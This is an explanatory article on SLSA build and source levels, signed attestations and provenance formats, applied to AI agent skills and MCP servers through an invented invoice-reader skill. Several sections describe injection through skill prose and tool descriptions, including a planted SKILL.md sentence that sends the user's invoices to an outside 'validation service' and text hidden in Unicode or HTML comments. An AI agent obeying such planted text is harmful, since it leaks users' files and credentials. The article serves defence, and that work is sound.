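# SLSA and signed attestations for software tools and AI skills

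## What problem do signed attestations solve for software and AI skills?

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an open specification for recording how software was produced and checking that record before running it. A community of developers maintains it within the Open Source Security Foundation. The records are signed statements called attestations, and the levels grade how hard they are to forge. Package registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python already distribute attestations. Developers are now applying the same methods to agent skills, which are directories of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads to perform a task, and to servers that provide tools to agents.

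People can usually read an open-source package's code on a site such as GitHub, but when they install the package by name, the file they receive comes from somewhere else. Ordinarily nothing ties that file to the source code they read. An attacker may have changed it on the way or built it from different code, and even a careful review of the source would miss this. Attestations are meant to tie the file to its source code.

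### From the repository to the user's machine

A software supply chain is the sequence of steps that ends in an artifact, which is any fixed piece of data that people distribute, such as a package, a container image, or a directory packed into one file. The maintainers of a typical package keep its source in a repository and accept changes there, ideally after a second person has reviewed them. To make a release, they start a job on a build platform, a hosted service such as GitHub Actions, which fetches the source and any other packages the project depends on and builds the package from them. The package goes to a registry, which maps each name and version to one particular file. The user's machine requests the package by name, receives the file (perhaps through a mirror that keeps copies), and runs it.

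The SLSA specification lists real attacks at almost every one of these points. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with repository access pushed a commit that redirected funds to the contractor. Attackers also broke into the PHP project's self-hosted git server and injected two malicious commits. Both attacks changed the source code, so a reader could in principle have found the changes.

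Reading the source code does not help against attacks later in the supply chain. The SolarWinds attackers compromised the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. Someone published a version of The Great Suspender, a browser extension, that did not come from its purported source code. The Codecov attacker bypassed the build and used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage bucket from which users downloaded directly. A researcher who ran mirrors for several popular registries could have served altered packages to everyone who relied on the mirrors. Attackers can also take over one of a project's dependencies, as with event-stream, or register a name close to a popular one and wait for a typing mistake, as with Browserify.

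SLSA's designers want evidence attached to each artifact, so that a user can check the file itself and has to trust a few build platforms instead of thousands of developers with upload rights. The older defence is access control. An organisation lets only the build platform upload, lets the platform read only from the proper repository, and infers that the output is genuine. SLSA's designers reject that inference because such settings are almost impossible to get right and keep right, and somebody usually ends up with access they should not have.

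### Digests, signatures and attestations

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from an artifact's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character digest for an artifact of any size, and changing a single comma in the artifact produces a completely different digest. The choice of method matters because, with the older MD5, an attacker can craft a malicious file that has the same digest as a harmless one.

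A digest is also useless unless someone checks the code against it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four major coding agents, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, that researchers at AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Marketplaces had pinned each plugin to a reviewed commit, which git identifies by a digest. The agents checked out the pinned commit but never verified that the code on disk matched it.

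The correct digest has to reach the user by a route that the attacker does not control. If it sits on the download page beside the file, whoever replaces the file can replace the digest too. Public-key signatures solve this by having the signer hold a private key and publish a matching public key. A program computes a signature from the private key and the artifact's digest, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for an altered file. The user only needs to know in advance which signer to expect, and can use that to check every later release too. PyPI and npm have moved to short-lived keys tied to an identity, so users now check for an expected name, such as a particular GitHub repository, instead of a stored key.

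A bare signature doesn't specify whether the signer meant "we wrote this", "this passed our tests" or something else, so the two sides have to agree on the meaning beforehand and keep separate keys for separate meanings. An attestation includes the meaning in the signed text, which identifies an artifact by its digest and makes an explicit statement about it. Provenance, the most important kind of attestation for supply chains, records where an artifact came from. According to GitHub's *Artifact attestations*, the provenance that GitHub signs includes the repository, the commit, the workflow that ran and the event that triggered it. A user who expects a package from one repository can then refuse a file that came from another or has no provenance. This check would have exposed both the Codecov upload and the altered Great Suspender, but only if someone had run it. GitHub itself states that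 producing attestations brings no security benefit unless someone verifies them.

### Skills and MCP servers

The Agent Skills *Specification*, a format that several companies' agents share, defines a skill as a directory containing at least a SKILL.md file. The file starts with a few lines of structured data, of which only a name and a description are required, followed by instructions to the agent in ordinary prose. The directory may also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents for it to consult, and assets such as templates.

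The example from here on is an invented skill, invoice-reader version 1.4.0, which reads suppliers' invoices and enters the amounts in a ledger. Its fictional publisher, example-org, keeps it in the repository example-org/skills.

```
invoice-reader/
├── SKILL.md                        name, description, instructions
├── scripts/extract_totals.py       pulls the amounts out of a PDF
├── references/supplier-formats.md  notes on unusual invoices
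└── assets/ledger-template.csv      an empty ledger
```

Agents load such a skill in stages. At startup the agent sees only the name and description, about 100 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). When the user asks it to book last month's invoices, it matches the request to the description, reads the whole of SKILL.md and follows the instructions there, which may tell it to read supplier-formats.md or run extract_totals.py. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation for its Claude models, Claude runs a script through the command line and receives only the output, not the code. This matters for security because an agent following invoice-reader will normally not have seen what its script does. The version number and the author's name are optional free text in SKILL.md, so anybody can type "example-org" there.

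A skill can skip most of the steps that ordinary packages go through. GitHub has a command that copies a skill directly from a repository into the agent's folder, optionally at a chosen release tag or commit. SLSA's model still applies because it allows a build that does nothing and counts a ZIP file of source code as a package. The build for invoice-reader packs the directory into one archive. This leaves far less room for tampering than compiling a large program, but the machine that packs the archive could still add a sentence to SKILL.md.

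An MCP server is another way to extend an agent. It is a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and services. A tool might query a database, call another company's service or run a calculation. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses which tool to call. It chooses based on what the server advertises, which *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes as a name, a natural-language description and an input schema. The model treats the description as trusted context, so a server's author can steer the agent through the description alone. Servers may also label their tools, for instance as read-only. Because a dishonest server can mislabel its tools, the protocol treats labels as hints, and it treats a tool with no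 label as potentially destructive (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

### Why installing a skill differs from installing a library

Ordinary libraries are dangerous because they run with the permissions of the program that loads them, and some packages run code during installation. A malicious script inside a skill poses the same kind of threat, and Anthropic tells users to treat adding a skill like installing software. The exposure depends on the product. Skills that run through Anthropic's API sit in a container without network access, while skills in Claude Code have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer.

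A skill can carry an attack in its prose as well as its code. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) describes the file as "not merely documentation" but operational text that can influence what the agent does. Suppose that SKILL.md in invoice-reader told the agent to send a copy of the invoice folder to a "validation service" at a given address before extracting any totals. No program in the directory would contain anything harmful, but the agent would read the sentence as part of its task and might well comply. It would have access to the user's files and perhaps to the user's credentials for mail or cloud storage. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that this mixture of natural language and program code exposes skills to attacks that traditional packages do not face. The skill's description is a third place to hide harmful content, which can bias an agent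 towards selecting the skill, according to *MalSkillBench* (2026).

Whether an agent follows such a sentence can depend on the model and the rest of the conversation. This makes a skill harder to judge than a library, because identical copies may cause harm on one machine but not on another.

Review habits from ordinary software don't transfer well to AI skills. The SLSA specification gives the example of a project that requires a second reviewer for every change except those to documentation, which it identifies by the .md extension. An attacker evades the rule by naming a malicious executable help.md. In a skill repository, the attacker could put malicious instructions directly in SKILL.md, which the rule also exempts and the agent follows. Even a careful human reviewer can miss some content. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* lists text in Unicode characters that models can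 read but people cannot see, and HTML comments, which are hidden when a browser displays the page. It also lists skills that fetch content from the web, where the instructions that reach the agent can change while the digest of the installed directory stays the same.

### Four questions inside the word "trusted"

The word "trusted" is used for four different questions that need different evidence. Anthropic advises people to use skills only from "trusted sources", meaning skills they wrote themselves or obtained from Anthropic. PyPI uses the name "Trusted Publishing" for a feature that lets projects upload packages with short-lived tokens instead of long-lived ones.

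A user can check whether a file's bytes are unchanged by comparing its digest with a reliable one. For example, this shows whether the archive on the user's disk is the invoice-reader 1.4.0 that example-org released.

Signed attestations help identify who released a software tool or AI skill. According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for attestations, a valid signature proves that the signer had access to an identity while building the package. In PyPI's example, version 4.0.0 of a package named sampleproject carries an attestation from the repository pypa/sampleproject. This shows that the file came from that repository unmodified, but the user must still decide whether to trust the repository. If the next release carries an attestation from "pypa/evil-sampleproject", or none, software can detect the change automatically.

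Provenance identifies the workflow, build platform and commit of example-org/skills that the publisher used to make the files. It can be accurate even if that commit contains the sentence about the validation service.

No digest, signature or provenance record can establish that a tool or skill is safe to run, and the organisations that distribute them say so. GitHub warns that attestations "are not a guarantee that an artifact is secure". PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for Trusted Publishing cautions that the feature "does not assert the safety of the code or the trustworthiness of its authors". npm's *Generating provenance statements* has a similar warning and explains that provenance instead offers a verifiable link to source code and build instructions that developers can audit. Somebody still has to do that audit, which for a skill means reading the prose as well as the scripts.

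### Three attackers

How far the answers to the first three questions help with the fourth depends on where the attacker stands.

An outsider, who controls neither example-org's accounts nor its build process, might alter the invoice-reader archive on a mirror, but comparing digests would catch that. Imitation is harder to catch because skill names carry no owner's prefix, as ramimac.me observes, and anyone can call a skill "official". TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that Zenity Labs, a security research group, had found attackers who cloned skills and only later added code to steal credentials. An imitator can correctly sign the copy under their own identity, so a user can detect the imitation from the signature only if they already know that invoice-reader should come from example-org/skills.

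The second attacker hijacks the pipeline, so example-org's real build process runs with the attacker's code in it. The attacker might get in through a poisoned dependency or a careless change to the release workflow, and PyPI warns that weaknesses in such a workflow can be equivalent to stolen credentials. The resulting provenance names the right repository and workflow. Harness, a software company, describes malicious packages in its account of ChainDrop, a worm that spread through npm, that kept valid SLSA provenance because the authorised build system had produced them.

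A malicious publisher can distribute a harmful skill without breaking into anything. If example-org itself writes the harmful sentence, builds the skill on a reputable platform and signs it, every statement in the attestation is true. The SLSA specification places this attacker outside what its controls can directly prevent, and gives the example of SpySheriff, a malicious program that its makers offered as protection against spyware. According to the specification, SLSA can help indirectly with open-source software, because provenance pushes the harmful behaviour into public source code where somebody may find it, but it does not help with closed-source software. Trust in the publisher must then rest on something else, such as a large and active group of users or a reputation that the publisher would not want to lose. The specification calls the choice "a judgement call with no straightforward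 answer".

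## What does SLSA guarantee at each level?

SLSA has two tracks, each with its own levels. Build Levels 0 to 3 describe how hard it is to tamper with a build or falsify its provenance. Source Levels 1 to 4 describe how strictly a repository's owners control changes to the code. A package may reach a high level in one track and a low level in the other, so a claim of "SLSA Level 3" is incomplete unless it names the track. In older documents, the claim may refer to an earlier set of levels that SLSA no longer uses.

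### From one ladder to two tracks

SLSA's developers released version 0.1 in June 2021 with a single scale of levels, SLSA 1 to 4, each of which combined requirements for source code, builds and provenance. According to SLSA's *Requirements* for that version, a project at SLSA 3 had to keep its source history for 18 months and build in an isolated environment. SLSA 4 also required two people to review every change, so a project with one maintainer could not reach it, however good its build platform was. Builds at SLSA 4 also had to be hermetic, which means they ran without network access and used only inputs that the project declared in advance.

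Version 1.0 came out in April 2023 and separated these subjects into tracks. OpenSSF, the foundation behind SLSA, wrote in *Draft Version 1.0 of SLSA Open for Comments* (2023) that it expected the division to make adoption easier. Version 1.0 contained only the Build track, and its *Threats & mitigations* page lists source threats with a note that the version does not address them. It also omitted hermetic builds and complete lists of dependencies, which the developers may bring back in a Build Level 4 that they have not yet defined.

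Version 1.1, approved in April 2025, mostly clarified the wording (SLSA, 2025). Version 1.2 followed in November and is compatible with 1.1. SLSA (2025) called it a major milestone because it added the Source track.

SLSA's *Tracks* still listed version 1.2 as current in early December 2026. Two more tracks exist as unapproved working drafts. The Build Environment track would help users detect tampering with the machines that run builds, and the Dependency track would record how an organisation brings in third-party packages. The Build Environment requirements could still change significantly, according to SLSA's *Current activities* page.

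### Build Levels 0 to 3

The Build track depends on separating the build steps, which the publisher writes, from the control plane, which the platform's operator runs. For invoice-reader, the steps are one command that packs the directory into an archive. The control plane prepares a machine for each build, starts the steps and, from Level 2, signs the provenance. SLSA treats the publisher as untrusted because an attacker may have taken over the publisher's account or slipped code into the steps. The levels measure how well the platform protects the control plane and other builds from those steps.

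Build Level 0 has no requirements. It suits software that someone builds and runs on the same machine, such as a quick test.

Build Level 1 requires provenance to exist. The publisher must build the same way each time, so that others can tell what a correct build looks like, and must pass the provenance on to users. The build platform must generate the provenance automatically and identify the artifact by digest. The platform does not have to sign anything and may be the maintainer's own laptop. This is enough to catch mistakes. If the maintainer of invoice-reader packs version 1.4.0 from a commit that never reached example-org/skills, the provenance records that commit, and anyone who looks for it in the repository will find it missing. But an attacker can write a false record in a text editor, and SLSA's *Build* page calls the level "trivial to bypass or forge".

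At Build Level 2, the publisher must run the build on a hosted platform that generates and signs the provenance itself. Someone on the user's side must also check that the provenance is authentic. This stops tampering after the build, because an attacker who alters the archive and edits the provenance to match would invalidate the signature.

Level 2 offers much less protection against an attacker whose code runs during the build. The platform must have some control that keeps build steps from falsifying the provenance, but the specification sets no minimum strength for it. Level 2 is meant to deter people with something to lose, such as an employee who might get fired. By SLSA's own account, an attack at this level "may be easy to perform".

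Build Level 3 asks the publisher only to choose a platform that meets it. Most of the work falls on the platform's operator, who usually has to make significant changes. The operator must keep the signing key in a secure store that only the build service can reach. The control plane must generate or verify the fields of the provenance, and the provenance must list every input that someone outside the platform can set. The operator must also isolate builds from one another, even when they belong to the same project. The SLSA specification gives five rules for this:

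- A build must not be able to reach any of the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- Two builds that run at the same time must not be able to influence each other, for example by altering each other's memory.
- A build must not be able to persist, or to influence the environment of a later build. The platform therefore has to provide a fresh environment for each one.
- A build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses. The output must be identical whether or not the build uses the cache.
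- The platform must not open services through which someone could influence a build remotely, unless the provenance records all such interactions as external parameters.

Everything else depends on the rule on the signing key, because whoever holds the key can sign provenance for any file. The cache rule is easier to break by accident. A cache stores intermediate results for later builds to reuse. In the specification's example, the file auth.cc contains a program's login check. An attacker compiles it with an option that makes the check always succeed, and the platform stores the result under the digest of auth.cc alone. The next legitimate build looks up the same digest and uses the sabotaged result, even though the source code is unchanged. The operator can prevent this by filing each result under all the inputs that produced it, including the compiler and its options. The operator must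 also either stop build steps from writing to the cache directly or require Level 3 provenance for each entry.

Even at Level 3, the build steps may report the digest of their own output without any check by the control plane. This is harmless. Suppose an attacker runs a build in a repository called evil/skills and claims the digest of the genuine invoice-reader archive. The attacker could have obtained the same provenance record without a false claim, by copying the genuine file into the build and out again. A user who expects example-org/skills will reject that record because it lists evil/skills as the source.

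Level 3 makes provenance very difficult to forge, but it does not make the build safe. The rules protect a well-intentioned build from outsiders and do not prevent a publisher from running a careless one. Build steps may download files from the internet or hand work to a machine outside the platform. If the release process for invoice-reader downloads a helper program from a website and the site's owner replaces it with a malicious one, the build runs it and the platform signs accurate provenance for the result. That provenance may not mention the helper, since SLSA requires only a best effort to list dependencies.

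The level also depends on the platform, not on whether the signature is valid. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, according to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), although several news reports credited the packages from that year's TanStack compromise with Level 3. On GitHub, developers who want Level 3 currently have to call a shared workflow instead of writing their own. If publishers attach their own machine to a hosted platform and it generates the provenance, that machine has to meet the level's requirements itself.

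### Source Levels 1 to 4

A build platform that follows every rule will still package whatever the repository contains. The Source track covers how the contents got there. The repository's owners decide what process a change must go through, and the platform that hosts the repository enforces that process and issues attestations about it.

Source Level 1 requires version control, such as git. Each revision must have a fixed, unique identifier, and the platform must be able to show people what changed between revisions. This lets a user identify an exact revision of invoice-reader and retrieve it later, but it does nothing to prevent malicious changes.

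At Source Level 2, nobody may rewrite the history. SLSA's *Source* page allows owners to remove material only for legal or privacy reasons, under a documented process. The platform also records who changed each branch or tag, and when, and publishes this as source provenance at the time of the change. A branch is a line of development whose latest commit keeps changing, while a tag such as v1.4.0 should always point to the same commit. Without this protection, an attacker could commit a malicious sentence to SKILL.md, release the skill, and then erase the commit to hide the evidence. The attacker could also move the v1.4.0 tag to a malicious commit, which everybody who installed the skill by that tag would then receive. Level 2 does not prevent malicious commits, but it preserves the evidence of them.

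Source Level 3 requires the platform to enforce the owners' own rules on the branches and tags they choose to protect. SLSA does not specify these rules, so one project might require every change to pass its tests, while another might require approval from an expert on the affected files. The platform can list the rules in its attestations under names that begin with ORG_SOURCE_. The owners define each name and must document its meaning. Level 3 is therefore good evidence that a project followed its rules, but little evidence that those rules were adequate.

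Source Level 4 requires two trusted people, either the author and a reviewer or two reviewers, to agree to every change on a protected branch. Their approval applies only to the final version, so an author who edits a change after approval needs approval again. Approval in one repository does not carry over to another. A contractor acting alone could not add the instruction to send invoices to a "validation service". A skill with only one maintainer cannot reach Level 4.

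An attacker can get malicious text past reviewers in Git by proposing two commits together, one that adds the text and one that removes it. The combined change looks empty, so reviewers may approve it. If the repository keeps both commits, the malicious one becomes part of the official history, and an attacker can persuade someone to install that exact commit. This matters for skills because GitHub's command can install directly from a chosen commit. SLSA's remedy is to put each commit through the full process, or to merge every approved change as a single new commit.

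The specification is inconsistent about whether automated accounts can skip review. The Level 4 requirements let owners permanently exempt a trusted robot, and give the dependency-updating bot Dependabot as an example. The chapter on threats describes an attacker taking over an exempt robot and recommends that two people review robots' changes too, which is safer. The specification also states that it has no solution for two reviewers who collude, a reviewer who approves without reading, or a malicious change that looks like an innocent bug. Such a change is probably easier to disguise in prose instructions, because the reviewer has to judge how an agent will act on them.

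### Why a lapse restarts the record

A control protects a repository only while it is on, so the Source track records each control from a specific starting revision. Suppose example-org turns on two-person review on 1 March. The record for that control starts with the next commit and doesn't cover older ones. On 10 June an administrator turns review off, pushes the sentence about the validation service, and turns review back on. The settings look correct again by 11 June. But under SLSA's rule, if a commit enters the branch while a control is off, the record must restart from a new revision once the control is back on. Otherwise, users would believe that two people had approved every change since 1 March.

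The restart does not remove the sentence from SKILL.md. Each commit represents the whole directory, so until somebody deletes the sentence, later commits will contain it even if two people reviewed them. A user could notice the problem by comparing the start of the record with the age of the code, but this is harder than it should be because the summary attestation that reports a Source Level does not have to include the length of the record. SLSA's developers list that length as a possible addition.

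### The threats from A to I

SLSA's threat model traces an artifact from its producer to its user and labels each point of attack with a letter. Threats A to C concern the source, D to G the build and delivery, and H and I the user's choices. The letters below are from version 1.2. Documents about version 1.0 assign some letters differently and use D for a compromised dependency.

| Threat | Known case | What SLSA offers |
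|---|---|---|
| A. Producer | SpySheriff's makers offered malware as protection against spyware | No direct control |
| B. Authoring and reviewing | A SushiSwap contractor redirected funds with a commit | Source Level 4 requires a second person; Level 3 enforces the owners' other rules; Level 2 protects the history |
| C. Source code management | Attackers broke into PHP's git server | Users must judge the host's safeguards; SLSA does not address flaws in the host's software |
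| D. External build parameters | Someone published The Great Suspender from code other than its purported source | Build Level 1 provenance, if a checker compares it with expectations |
| E. Build process | The SolarWinds attackers planted an implant in the build platform | Build Level 2 against simple forgery; Level 3 against key theft, cache poisoning and interference between builds |
| F. Artifact publication | The Codecov attacker uploaded a malicious file with leaked credentials | Build Level 1 exposes missing or mismatched provenance; Level 2 exposes altered provenance |
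| G. Distribution channel | A researcher's mirrors could have served malicious packages | Build Levels 1 and 2, if the user's side checks the download |
| H. Package selection | An attacker uploaded a package with a name close to Browserify's | Build Level 2 against dependency confusion; no direct control against lookalike names |
| I. Usage | Attackers can log in with default credentials | No control |

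SLSA's developers regard F as the most direct threat because it is the easiest to carry out. An attacker who can upload a file has no reason to break into a build platform. A project with limited time should therefore reach Build Level 2, and have someone check the provenance, before working on Level 3.

The specification's SolarWinds entry overstates what Level 3 protects against. The isolation rules make it harder for an attacker who starts inside one build to reach the signing key or leave behind something that persists after the build. They do not help once an attacker controls the platform, because the attacker then controls the component that writes and signs the provenance. The specification states elsewhere that Level 3 does not cover a compromise of the platform, for example by a malicious insider.

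Threat H includes two similar attacks, dependency confusion and typosquatting. Many package managers identify packages only by name, as *Defender's Perspective* (Kydyraliev, 2024) points out, and both attacks exploit this. In dependency confusion, an attacker registers the name of a company's internal package in a public registry, and a badly configured machine fetches the attacker's version. If the company builds at Level 2 and checks its expectations for that name, the installation fails because the attacker cannot produce signed provenance from the company's repository. In typosquatting, the user requests the wrong name, such as invoice-readr. SLSA ties expectations to names, so the attacker's package could match every expectation for invoice-readr and pass. Its provenance would still point an investigator to its source code, which the specification calls a mild deterrent.

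### What SLSA does not cover

SLSA explicitly excludes code quality. A level does not show whether the developers followed secure coding practices, so a Build Level 3 package can contain an ordinary bug that lets an attacker in. SLSA also excludes producers who intend harm, though it can reduce the damage that one dishonest employee does inside an honest organisation. The threat model also leaves out availability. A registry may stop serving a package or its provenance, or a publisher may delete the source code after a release so that nobody can inspect it.

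Of the things a SLSA level excludes, users are most likely to overlook dependencies. Suppose extract_totals.py, the script in invoice-reader, uses a separate library to read PDF files. If Example-org builds the skill at Build Level 3, the skill has that level even if the library's author uploads files from a laptop with no provenance. The level covers one build and is not transitive, meaning it does not depend on the levels of the skill's dependencies. SLSA has no single level for an artifact together with all its dependencies. In the event-stream attack, the attacker controlled an innocuous dependency and published a malicious version of it without changing its source code.

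A transitive level would be more useful to users, but hardly any project could reach it. Invoice-reader would need a compliant PDF library, which would need its own compliant libraries and a compliant compiler, which was itself built with an earlier compiler. Each project would have to wait for its dependencies, so work would start at the far end of the chain, which SLSA's developers consider the least risky part. Independent levels let all projects improve at the same time and start where the risk is greatest. The developers say they learned this from introducing other security controls at Google.

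Users who want more assurance can apply SLSA recursively, checking the provenance of each dependency and of its own dependencies in turn. This would have exposed the malicious event-stream package. According to SLSA's *Dependency Track* draft, however, most open-source projects do not yet publish the necessary attestations, and recursive checking is not achievable across most of the ecosystem.

The draft therefore requires evidence from the organisation that uses the dependencies. At its first level, Inventoried, the organisation's intake system records each package it admits. At the second, Controlled, builds must get all third-party packages through that system, which checks their integrity and signs the records. At the third, Screened, the system blocks every other route and keeps its signing key out of reach of the packages' code. The third level is a response to the Shai-Hulud attacks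 on npm, in which malicious packages stole credentials through scripts that ran on installation.

The draft is not finished enough to rely on. Its summary table requires screening against a malware feed at the third level, but the detailed text leaves such policies to the organisation. The draft also covers only dependencies that go into a build, so the track would not currently apply to the PDF library if extract_totals.py loads it when running on the user's machine.

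### Trusting a few platforms

Both tracks follow a principle that SLSA's developers call "trust platforms, verify artifacts". Hardening and assessing a build platform takes skilled people a lot of time, but checking that a file came from that platform is easy to automate. A security engineer can examine one platform thoroughly, decide which level to trust its signatures for, and let software check every package the platform produces. The manual work then stays nearly constant as the number of packages grows. The developers conclude that organisations should trust as few platforms as possible and focus their effort on those.

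The objection is that a failure at one of those platforms affects everyone who trusts it. An attacker who controls a widely used build platform can sign accurate-looking provenance for malicious versions of thousands of packages, and every check that relies on the platform's signature will pass. If example-org hosts its repository and runs its builds on GitHub, one company vouches for both the source and the build. Level 3 does not remove this dependence. SLSA's developers acknowledge that "the trust root moves rather than disappears", and with GitHub's shared workflows it moves from individual developers to whoever controls the workflow.

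Users also have few ways to judge a platform. The specification suggests questions to ask, such as how many employees can influence a build and how the operator prevents abuse of that access. Operators may answer these themselves and publish their evidence, or hire an auditor, in which case the evidence need not be public. Either way, most users will rely on the platform's reputation. The Build Environment track might help, since its draft calls for hardware that can measure and attest to the state of the build system.

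SLSA's developers reply that users have to trust some platform whatever they do. This is a good answer to anyone who would rather trust every maintainer with upload rights, because maintainers also lose credentials and make mistakes, and nobody can assess thousands of them. However, it does not show that users should rely on one platform's claims alone. A user can trust a platform only up to Level 2 even if its operator claims Level 3, or can ask for independent confirmation of the build.

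Reproducible builds make that second opinion possible. A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives the same bytes. Two or more independent platforms can then build the same source and compare digests, and an attacker would have to compromise all of them to go unnoticed. The Go programming language already works in a similar way. A central service packages most Go code, and people trust it because anyone can repeat its work and a public database confirms that all users get the same file. SLSA accepts independent rebuilding as one way to meet the Build Levels but does not require it, partly because some builds are hard to reproduce and companies may not want to share private source code with rebuilders. The rebuilders must also be independent of each other, since a flaw in software they all run could let an attacker compromise them all.

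Skills should be among the easiest artifacts to rebuild. Packing invoice-reader involves no compiler, so if the packing tool fixes the order and timestamps of the files, anyone who starts from the same commit should get the same archive. Comparing the archives would reveal a sentence that the build platform added to SKILL.md, but not one that was already in the commit, because every rebuild would include it.

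## What is inside a signed attestation, and who signs it?

The attestation for invoice-reader 1.4.0 is a short text file, separate from the archive it describes. It has three layers, and a different specification defines each. The outer layer is an envelope that holds the signature. The middle layer is a statement that identifies the archive and the kind of claim. It uses a format from in-toto, a framework for signed records of supply-chain steps. The inner layer is the claim, called the predicate, which describes the build in SLSA's provenance format. SLSA recommends this combination but accepts other formats that carry the same information.

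### The envelope

The envelope format is DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. With its long values cut short, the envelope for invoice-reader looks like this:

```
{
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
  "payload": "eyJfdHlwZSI6Imh0dHBzOi8v...",
  "signatures": [{"sig": "MEUCIQDk..."}]
}
```

The payload is the statement in base64, an encoding that turns any bytes into plain characters and that anyone can decode. The payload type specifies how to read the decoded bytes and, according to Google Cloud, is the same for every in-toto statement.

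The signature covers both. Under the *DSSE Protocol* (2024), the signing program joins the type and the statement into one string, puts the length of each in front of it, and signs the whole string:

```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json N {"_type": ...
```

Here 28 is the length of the type in bytes, and N is the length of the statement. The lengths fix where the type ends and the statement begins, so an attacker cannot shift the boundary to turn one signed message into another. The signature also covers the type, so an attacker cannot pass off one kind of message as another. The protocol includes a recommendation against generic types such as application/json, because two programs might interpret the same JSON differently.

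Adding even one space to the statement breaks the signature. A checker must also use exactly the bytes it verified. If one program verifies the envelope and another parses it again, the two might extract different payloads, for instance when the envelope has two payload entries.

A signature can include a key ID, a hint about which public key to try. Debian's *envelope.proto*, a copy of the official schema, labels this hint as unauthenticated. An attacker can change it without breaking the signature, so a checker may use it to save time but not to decide whom to trust. An envelope can also hold several signatures. Example-org could tell its users to require valid signatures from any two of three known keys, and two signatures from the same key would count as one.

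Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that a valid signature shows who produced a payload, but not that its claims are true or that it includes every relevant fact. The envelope also cannot prevent anyone from deleting it, so a checker that expects an attestation has to treat a missing one as a failure.

### The statement and the provenance

This is the complete statement for invoice-reader 1.4.0, with invented digests and run details:

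```json
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "invoice-reader-1.4.0.zip",
    "digest": {
      "sha256": "3f1c9a0e7b52d8466e0fa1b39c47d2e85a6b10fc94e3d7728b5f06c1ad93e427"
    }
  }],
  "predicateType": "https://slsa.dev/provenance/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "https://slsa-framework.github.io/github-actions-buildtypes/workflow/v1",
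      "externalParameters": {
        "workflow": {
          "repository": "https://github.com/example-org/skills",
          "ref": "refs/tags/v1.4.0",
          "path": ".github/workflows/release.yml"
        }
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "uri": "git+https://github.com/example-org/skills@refs/tags/v1.4.0",
        "digest": {"gitCommit": "b81e4d0c5f7a2396e1d4c08b7a35f96e2c10d84b"}
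      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "https://github.com/actions/runner/github-hosted"},
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "https://github.com/example-org/skills/actions/runs/1042/attempts/1",
        "startedOn": "2026-09-14T10:02:11Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `subject` identifies the archive. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, programs match it purely by digest, and the name is optional. The attestation therefore still matches if somebody renames the archive. Matching by digest also means an attacker could answer a request for version 1.4.0 with the genuine 1.3.0 archive, which might have a known flaw, and its genuine attestation. The digest and signature would both be correct, and only the old tag in the provenance would reveal the switch.

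A subject may list several digests of the same file, each made with a different hash algorithm, and in-toto accepts the file if any one of them matches. A checker that still accepts MD5 could therefore accept a file that matches the MD5 digest but not the SHA-256 one. A skill that users copy as a loose directory has no single digest, a problem the OpenSSF Model Signing format solves by listing a digest for each file.

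The `predicateType` specifies the kind of claim, so the same envelope and statement can carry a test result or a list of components. SLSA changes the version number at the end of its `predicateType` only when a new version would break existing programs.

The `buildDefinition` in the provenance describes the build's inputs. Its `buildType` identifies the build template, here a GitHub Actions workflow, and determines what the parameters mean. Its `externalParameters` are the values that someone outside the platform can set, which for invoice-reader are the repository, the tag and the workflow file. SLSA treats these values as untrusted even when the platform records them correctly, because anyone can have GitHub build evil/skills and get accurate provenance for it.

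SLSA advises platforms to keep these parameters few. A setting such as a compiler option should sit in the source repository, where checking the source also checks the setting. The command that packs invoice-reader is in release.yml, so the commit already determines it. SLSA tells checkers to reject external parameters they do not recognise, rather than ignore them as programs normally do, because one of them might have changed the build. A platform may also record `internalParameters`, which it sets itself. They help with debugging or repeating a build, and users do not need to check them.

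The `resolvedDependencies` field lists what the build fetched. Example-org requested the tag v1.4.0, and GitHub resolved it to a particular commit. Someone can move a tag, but a reviewer can use the commit's identifier to find the exact text of SKILL.md that went into the archive. If a build downloads a script that downloads another file, the list should include both. The sample provenance in Google Cloud's *Build Type* lists the source commit and a container image that ran as part of the build. Invoice-reader's provenance does not list the PDF library that extract_totals.py uses, because the build only packs the directory and never fetches the library.

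The `runDetails` field describes this particular run. Its `builder.id` represents everything users must trust in the build, including the hardware and the platform's staff. Platforms must use different identifiers for modes with different security. For example, GitHub's own machines may share an identifier, while each machine that a customer attaches might need its own. A checker must accept only specific pairs of signer and builder, so GitHub can sign provenance for GitHub Actions but not for Google Cloud Build. The optional `metadata` field helps an investigator find the build's logs.

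Whether example-org could falsify a field depends on the Build Level. At Level 1, example-org can write the whole record itself. The table covers the higher levels and assumes the platform works as it should.

| Field | Who supplies it | Could example-org falsify it at Level 2? | At Level 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Build steps or platform | Yes | Yes, but this gains an attacker nothing |
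| `buildType` | Platform | Only by getting past controls that may be weak | No |
| `externalParameters` | Example-org chooses the values; the platform records them | Only by getting past controls that may be weak; some values may be missing | No, and the list must be complete |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Build steps or platform | Yes, if the build steps supply it | SLSA's text is unclear; entries may be missing |
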